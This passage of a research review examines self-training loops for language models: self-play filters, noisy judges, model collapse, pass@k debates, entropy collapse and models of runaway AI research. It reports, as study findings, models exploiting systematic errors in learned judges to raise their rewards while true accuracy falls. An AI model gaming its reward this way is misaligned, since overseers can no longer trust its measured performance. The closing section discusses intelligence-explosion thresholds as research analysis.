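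The type of error matters as well as the amount. The best score was 0.854 when 10% of individual test results were independently wrong, compared with 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were reversed. Errors from a language model acting as judge can be worse. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced the real tests, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and scores later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones.

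Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, the contrast between random and systematic errors makes sense. A judge that errs at random penalizes a good solution on one occasion and rewards it on the next, so its errors partly cancel out. If the judge always makes the same mistake, the model can exploit it.

### When the model also writes the problems

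Those experiments used fixed problems with correct answers. In proposer-solver training, the problems themselves can be faulty. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the rewards from that of the admission filter, the rule that decides which problems enter the training data.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as both proposer and solver on Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. The filter admits only programs that run successfully twice with the same output, and turning it off lets in anything in a readable format.

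The solver's reward depends on either whether its answer matches the program's real output or how many of its 16 answers agree. The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed the program would give.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. The model had never seen the language before, and every valid expression in it has exactly one answer. The table shows the final accuracy for all seven configurations.

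| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
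| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Original model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the filter succeeded and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. The same pattern appeared on tests of writing programs and of finding inputs. In the third row, neither reward uses a program's real output, so only the filter checks anything against reality, but the model still scored 0.67.

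With the filter off, the two kinds of solver reward failed for different reasons. With the agreement reward, the solver's answers soon matched one another almost perfectly and were almost all wrong, much as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. With the reward based on real output, the training data filled up with programs whose output depends on random ordering, how decimals are displayed, or side effects. Such a program may print something different each time, so comparing an answer with one run's output is a poor test of the solver's reasoning.

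The artificial language rules out that kind of program. Without a filter, the solvers whose rewards used the real output stayed close to the original model's accuracy in that language, and only the solvers rewarded for agreement got worse. With 150 test expressions, the difference between accuracies of 0.58 and 0.60 is three expressions, so these results don't show that the filter adds much when every problem has a definite answer and the reward checks it.

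### Is filtering the problems enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, and that without one, no reward is enough. This holds for their Python runs but is too strong as a general rule. Shafayat and colleagues used real competition problems with definite answers, yet training on agreement still collapsed. Pu and colleagues also penalized moving away from the original model, with a coefficient ten times as large as in that experiment, which may have helped prevent collapse. Their longest runs were 700 steps, so collapse could still have occurred later.

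The proposer's reward probably made matters worse when the filter was off. The output of a program that prints something different each time is nearly impossible to predict, so the solver almost always fails and the proposer gets close to the maximum reward. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gets no reward for a problem the solver never solves. A similar rule might have slowed the collapse, although the proposer would still get a high reward for a program whose output the solver occasionally guessed by luck.

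### Letting a few bad problems through

Pu and colleagues then varied how strict the filter was, using the configuration from the table in which neither reward checks the real output. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100%, where the leak rate is the share of rejected programs that the filter lets through anyway.

With a leak rate of 5%, the difference between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate but fell to 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, a broader average over several tests was still slightly above its starting value, and it fell below that value only at 70%. A developer who watched only the broader average would have missed the collapse on the task the model was training on.

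Part of the jump at 5% may come from the measurement itself, since no answer to a program that crashes can be correct. Even so, a widening gap between agreement and accuracy looks like a useful early warning, provided the developer has true answers to check against.

In another run, the filter was strict for the first 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. After 450 steps, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the filter stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm. Results may vary a lot between runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

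### Why a live loop may tolerate less error

The collapse at a 40% leak rate can't be compared directly with Plesner and colleagues' results, because a leak rate isn't an error rate. The leak rate is the share of bad programs that get through the filter, and the share of training data that is bad also depends on how many bad programs the proposer writes. Suppose the proposer writes 1,000 programs, and the filter should reject half of them. A 5% leak admits 25 bad programs along with 500 good ones, so about 5% of the new training data is bad. If the proposer gets worse and the filter should reject 900 of the 1,000, the same leak admits 45 bad programs and only 100 good ones, so 31% is bad. At a 40% leak rate, the same change in the proposer raises the bad share from 29% to 78%.

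In a live loop, training on bad problems changes the model, which may then write more of them. This can't happen with a fixed set of problems, because the model's mistakes don't change the questions. Bad problems also stay in the live loop's training pool, so the solver can train on them again, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time.

Pu and colleagues describe this in terms of J, which for their filter is 1 minus the leak rate because the filter always admits valid programs. J is still 0.6 at the point of collapse, so they conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because J in *Rate or Fate?* describes how a verifier judges answers, while theirs describes how a filter selects problems. The solver in these runs was also training on agreement, which can cause collapse without any bad problems. To find out how much the live loop matters,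 researchers could train one solver on a fixed pool and another in a live loop, with the same reward and the same known share of bad problems.

### The better-informed proposer

In the Python experiments, when the filter was off and the solver trained on agreement, the loop surprisingly collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used real outputs than if it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that the better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily, so the solver reaches false agreement sooner.

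This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox is only about speed. In the artificial language, the better-informed proposer led to higher final accuracy (0.38 vs. 0.18). With the filter on, the better-informed proposer did no harm in either setting.

### The limit of a strict filter

A strict filter kept the loop stable, but the model still stopped improving. In the best Python run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still adding new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on old problems until about step 440, when it stalled. Late in training with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's attempts entered the training data.

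Letting more bad programs through left the share of usable problems about the same up to a leak rate of 20%. The share rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable problems to the requirement that problems match the solver's ability. They suggest a better curriculum or occasional problems from outside, which is consistent with how the questions narrowed in R-Zero.

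### Why repeated copying helps at first

Performance can also rise and then fall without any reward to exploit. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proves this for linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The first model trains on real data with noisy labels. Each later model trains on new inputs labeled with the previous model's unchecked predictions.

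Each new model is an incomplete copy of the last, because there are too few examples to determine it fully. What gets lost is partly noise from the original labels, which helps, and partly real signal, which hurts. In the simplest case, the inputs vary much more in one direction than in all others, and the signal lies in that direction. Let s be the strength of that direction, r² the size of the signal, σ² the noise in the original labels, and τ the number of adjustable numbers per example, minus 1. After t rounds of copying, the expected error is B + V, where

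B(t) = r²s (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

V(t) = V(t − 1)/(1 + τ) + τr²s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

and V(0) = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)². B is the error from lost signal and V is the error from noise and random sampling. With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, the formulas give these values.

| Rounds of copying | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from lost signal | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
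| Error from noise | 4.04 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Total error | 4.07 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

The total error falls for the first three rounds and then rises, because copying removes noise quickly and signal slowly. After enough rounds, the model loses the signal entirely and predicts zero for every input. A stronger signal direction delays this.

Wu and colleagues also show how to estimate the best stopping point from the training data. Their theory may help explain why a few rounds of self-training can improve a model even when nobody checks its answers. It doesn't explain the sudden collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where the model learned a shortcut to a higher reward instead of gradually forgetting.

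### Model collapse, old data and checking

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, popularized the term "model collapse" for this kind of decline. They trained a series of models, each largely on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models drifted further from the original data. The result raised concern that AI-generated text on the internet would ruin future models.

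Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the decline depends on discarding the old data. If each new model trains on the original data plus all the data generated so far, the error stays bounded. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements, generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate, and estimates the average again.

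If each round uses only the newest 100 measurements, every round adds a new sampling error of the same size, so the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The 25th estimate typically has five times the error of the first. If each round uses all the measurements so far, each new batch has less influence than the last. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The typical error therefore never exceeds 1.28 times the original, even though only 4% of the data is real by the 25th estimate.

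Keeping old data limits the damage, but improving the model requires a way to select better data. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combined the two. A reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences, was first trained on 15% of the available human labels. The model then labelled more examples and trained on the labels it was most confident about, while keeping the data from earlier rounds. Its performance improved by an average of 7.9% and came close to that of a model trained on all the human labels. The loop stopped when too few confident labels remained.

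An independent checker can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and each new model reproduces the accuracy of its training data. Without checking, accuracy stays at 70% at best. If a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 95.7% of the accepted answers are correct, rising to 99.5% after another round. If it instead accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 66% and then to 62%. As in *Rate or Fate?*, the direction changes at J = 0, where the checker accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

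The models in the original collapse experiments had no checker, unlike most self-training loops in this field, so their decline is weak evidence about loops that use a proof checker or reliable tests. A checker removes wrong answers, but it can't bring back a correct method that the model has stopped using. Old data can, which is one reason to keep it even when the checker is perfect. Polu and colleagues used a proof checker for their theorem prover and also included human-written proofs in every round's training data.

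## Do these loops create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a language model new abilities. Some argue that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions that the starting model could already produce. Accuracy on a single attempt then rises, but the solvable region at a large number of attempts, such as 256 or 1,024, barely grows. Others argue that many rounds of training let a model combine its skills into solutions that the starting model would almost never have sampled, so the solvable region grows even at a large number of attempts.

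The answer affects how long a loop's gains can compound. Suppose loops only make existing abilities more reliable, and a loop makes eight attempts per problem. It can still bring new problems within reach for many rounds, for example by raising their pass rates from 0.5% to 5%. But it should stall once it reliably solves whatever the starting model could solve in hundreds of attempts. If loops can also create new abilities, the starting model doesn't set this limit.

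### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives the first view a theoretical basis. Its argument, like the earlier one about learnable information in self-play, relies on a model's limited computing power. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can require an impractically long search. A model may therefore give one response a higher probability than any other and still seldom write it.

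Sharpening is any training that makes a model more likely to write the responses it scores highly. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them by their probability, and trains on the highest-scoring one. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the base model has enough coverage, meaning that it already gives good responses a reasonable probability. But they also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can succeed without this coverage, so their theory doesn't fully support the view that these loops make existing abilities more reliable rather than creating new ones.

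They use the model's own confidence as the reward, but the same formula applies when a verifier supplies it. If training penalises moving away from the base model, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

If correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β = 0.2, the odds of a correct response grow by a factor of about 148. A pass rate of 1% rises to 60%, one in a billion rises to about one in seven million, and a pass rate of zero does not change.

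This ideal never lowers a pass rate, so pass@k should never fall at any k, but in practice it often falls at large k.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

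They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

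Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled as the model became much more reliable on those it could solve, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell by about 58.

Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model with both few and many attempts per problem, which shows that the benchmarks left room for improvement even with many attempts.

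### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the pass rate on problem A from 30% to 80% and lowers the pass rate on problem B from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 51.0% | 96.2% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40.1% | 50.4% | 61.3% |

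Pass@1 depends mostly on A. With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve A, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from B, where the chance of success falls from 92% to 23%. Performance on B can get worse even if training never penalises a correct solution to it. As in ray interference, updates that help with A may move the model away from what it needs to solve B.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the effort in standard training goes to problems like A. If p is the pass rate, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 at 1%, and practically zero at 12.5%. Improving on a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore usually adds almost nothing to pass@256.

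A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model was trained on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number of others. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model learned nothing new.

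Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@16 from training on it further. With eight attempts per problem, the weight is about 6 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two, 0.2 for three, and zero for four or more. The model can still learn from problems with no successes because wrong attempts get a reward of −1, with no group average subtracted, so training makes those attempts less likely. The table compares the method with plain reinforcement learning, which trains on all problems equally.

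| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, with gating | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, plain training | Pass@256, with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, gating preserved what the base model could solve but added little. The ten-point gain on AIME is only three problems out of 30. So the loss at large k seems avoidable, but avoiding it does not by itself expand the set of problems the model can solve.

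### Longer training and more attempts

*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argued that the pattern is specific to domains in which base models are already well trained, and that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve other problems that it couldn't solve before. Its training run lasted thousands of steps and covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

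Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Invisible Leash?* with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. They counted the questions that both models solved at least once and those that only one solved.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
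| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may miss a very rare solution the second time. But chance alone would not make losses outnumber gains so consistently. Most of these researchers also worked on ProRL's successor, so they had no obvious reason to prefer an unfavourable result.

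ProRL expanded the range of problems the model could solve on a few tasks, including one type of graph colouring, where it kept its advantage over the base model even at the largest number of attempts tested. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *ProRL*, started from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 made the model improve again, while continuing with 16 eventually made it worse. The plateau was therefore partly due to too few attempts per problem.

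Their theory suggests why. An update raises the correct responses in its sample and lowers the wrong ones, both of which help. When rewards are mostly positive, it also tends to lower everything outside the sample, including correct responses that the model happened not to write. A correct approach that appears in 1% of attempts is usually missing from a sample of 16, but from a sample of 512 only 0.6% of the time. (The proof covers one update to the choice of a single token, so it's a guide to real training rather than a guarantee.)

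Results from a much larger model support parts of both views. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a 1-trillion-parameter base model. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. The model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% after 5,200.

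Part of the early rise may come from learning to write longer solutions, since the base model tended to give short ones. Tang and colleagues also conclude that pretraining sets a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can reach. A plateau in one training run can't establish that. In BroRL, for example, a plateau ended when the training method changed.

### Combining skills

The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, because researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations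 the model already knew. Neither next-token prediction on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions produced these results.

Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up with trained models at large k (many attempts per problem) mainly on tasks the base models already do well. If a base model solves 95% of a benchmark's problems within 256 attempts each, the benchmark leaves little room to show a new ability.

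The strongest 2026 study on the new-abilities side is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar with rules such as "replace dff with b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if the final letter was right. Level 1 problems can be solved within that limit using the basic rules. Harder levels take too many basic steps to fit, so the model has to find shortcuts.

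Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10, 3 and 1 of the 16 held-out problems at levels 1, 2 and 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on only levels 1 to 3, the model solved problems from the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

Because the researchers knew the whole grammar, they could see that the model had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step, which its earlier training had never included. These merged steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook basic steps at around 12,500, so a short experiment would have missed them.

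The model fine-tuned on accepted solutions improved faster at first and then levelled off. It learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. Group comparison discouraged these shortcuts when they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same problem.

The token limit makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because with a higher limit the base model might have solved some hard problems by the long route. Still, the shorter method was new. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

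A loop won't necessarily teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit (keeping only the last digit of the sum). Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. The table shows pass@64 on combinations of two to four operations before and after the same reinforcement learning, grouped by how many worked examples of combinations the model had seen first.

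| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

Without examples, the two Qwen models never got a reward to learn from, much like the model that failed every hard graph puzzle. Gemma did equally badly on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which was enough to start the feedback.

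This may explain why studies of skill combination disagree. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning enabled models to combine three to five parts, but only if they had already seen some two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they usually failed problems that needed both, which matches what Yuan and colleagues found for training on single functions. Results are better when the training problems require combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

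A model that can combine familiar features in new ways can still fail on qualitatively new problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in unfamiliar ways, but almost none that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be right, since the papers looked at different parts of the models' behaviour.

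### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. If two possible next tokens each have a 50% chance, the entropy is 1 bit, and if the chances are 99% and 1%, it is 0.08 bits. In an entropy collapse, the average entropy falls so low that repeated attempts at a problem are nearly identical. The model then stops finding rare solutions, and group comparison gives it fewer mixed results to learn from.

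*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, because rewarding a choice makes the model more likely to choose it again. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more specifically to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When training skipped those tokens, entropy rose instead of falling.

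Algorithms that raise the reward faster also tend to be less stable. Tang and colleagues compared algorithms on their 104-billion-parameter model and found that CISPO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. Of these three, CISPO also had the highest risk of collapse and GRPO the lowest. A fourth algorithm, GSPO, kept entropy high but did little to encourage longer reasoning.

But the level of entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, not far below DAPO's 77.2%. The model trained with Clip-Cov, which limits updates to certain tokens to preserve variety, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers reached the length limit and stopped following the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so training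 had little signal to help the model recover.

Low entropy also explains only part of the loss at large k. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models had higher entropy in their word choices than before training but produced fewer distinct final answers, so varied wording does not guarantee varied solutions.

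Besides gating and larger samples, developers can preserve variety by giving successful attempts less weight, stopping training early, or adjusting the clipping rule that limits each update. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the limit on increases in a token's probability tends to reduce entropy, and the limit on decreases tends to raise it. DAPO and ProRL loosen the limit on increases to keep entropy from falling.

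A penalty for moving away from a reference model is a less certain remedy. In Tang and colleagues' tests, removing the penalty led entropy to collapse and the reward to crash. Yue and colleagues found that adding it left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The penalty can keep a run stable without preserving the solutions a model finds only over many attempts, so developers need to measure pass@k directly.

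### Is the dispute about definitions?

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero. If any solution with a nonzero probability counts as an existing ability, then no training can create a new one, and the view that these loops only make existing abilities more reliable is true by definition. But a solution with a probability of one in a billion needs about 690 million attempts for an even chance of appearing once, so no training run would find it by sampling.

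Long solutions make the distinction even less clear because small gains per step compound. If training raises a model's success rate on each step of a 200-step proof from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the proof rises from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%. This improvement in per-step reliability would look like a new ability to someone who checked only whether the model completed the proof.

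Qu suggests measuring how often the starting model produces a complete solution within the budget, and whether it can carry out each part separately, instead of asking the general question. If the model already produces complete solutions, training should mostly make them more reliable. If it can only carry out the parts, training may produce a new combination, as long as the model occasionally solves the whole problem. Qu's results support the first measurement better than the second, since models that could perform both operations often learned nothing.

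A factual disagreement remains even when the number of attempts per problem is fixed. On standard mathematics and code benchmarks, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, most of the measured change comes from existing abilities becoming more reliable, and pass@k at large k often falls. On tasks built to require new combinations of skills, pass@k at large k can rise from zero. For a self-training loop, the most relevant number of attempts is the number it makes per problem during training. A problem whose pass rate rises from 0.1% to 10% becomes solvable in practice for a loop that makes eight attempts, whether or not the base model could have solved it in 1,024.

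### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems solved major open problems in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

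Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions from their training data. The results show that current systems can find proofs well beyond those humans already know, but not how much of that ability came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from the computing spent on each problem.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. But neither company appears to have published its training problems, the number of rounds or the base model's pass rates. AlphaProof's training is better documented, and its earlier versions could not match the final one on Olympiad problems even with far more search. This is evidence that a training loop can expand the range of problems a model can solve, though AlphaProof used a specialised search system.

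Giving each base model thousands of attempts at the same theorems would settle the question for the 2026 models. Lean could check the formal proofs automatically, but only the companies have the models.

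## Could such a loop run away, and could its overseers keep up?

In a runaway, each gain leads to another at least as large, as long as no limit intervenes. People use the word for three processes: rapid growth on one kind of task, growth that spreads to all tasks, and AI improving the research that produces AI. They often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others, although the three have different limits.

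### Three kinds of runaway

Addition is the clearest case of rapid growth on one kind of task. A program can generate sums of any length and check them with little computation, so the loop need not run out of problems or the means to check answers. Longer sums, however, require more computation per attempt and a lower error rate per digit.

Growth on addition doesn't spread to all tasks, because a model that gets better at carrying digits learns nothing about contract law. Growth across all tasks would need much stronger transfer between them, or a separate supply of good problems for each one. Answers on many other tasks are also harder to check. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, so a loop has to rely on learned judges, which it can exploit. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned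 why AI companies were paying for separate training environments to teach skills such as using a web browser or Excel if their models would soon learn as flexibly as people do.

AI could speed up AI research with only the skills that this research uses. The research has an almost unlimited supply of questions, but checking the answers takes a lot of time and computing. A machine that checks one answer per second can check about 31 million in a year, while one that needs a week for each training experiment can finish 52. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider both the computing needed for experiments and the time needed to train new systems as possible bottlenecks.

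Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson measure this by how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates as long as this number stays above 1, but slows if it is below 1, even though the AI keeps improving.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The model describes AI development as a whole, including researchers, computers and existing AI systems. It does not measure any actual training loop.

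In the model,

speed of progress = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here x is AI's capability in research and r is the baseline speed set by people and computing. The function f(x) falls as research gets harder, and Φ is the boost from AI's help. The boost depends on the capability AI had some time earlier, because an improvement takes a while to reach the next system. Whether a small gain grows or fades depends on

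R = χa / σ

where a is how strongly a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that potential that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder.

For example, suppose capability rises by 0.01 on Burtsev's scale, which could make research 3% more productive. If only half of that potential gain is realized, research becomes 1.5% more productive. If further progress becomes 2% harder, R is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the gain shrinks with each development cycle. If the full 3% were realized, R would be 1.5 and the gain would grow. R plays the same role as m in the earlier toy model.

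R does not depend on the baseline speed r. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty, so progress can be fast with R below 1 or slow with R above 1.

Burtsev then compares four scenarios that differ only in a. Capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, arrives at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The feedback delay is half a year. The values of R below follow from Burtsev's formula.

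| Scenario | a | R at start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid AGI-to-ASI | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

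In the smooth scaling scenario, R never gets close to 1, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well short of AGI, and ASI arrives 71 years earlier. Nothing in the equation jumps at R = 1, so a scenario in which R peaked slightly below 1 would give nearly the same dates. Whether R exceeds 1 determines whether small gains grow, but it's a poor guide to how soon powerful AI will arrive.

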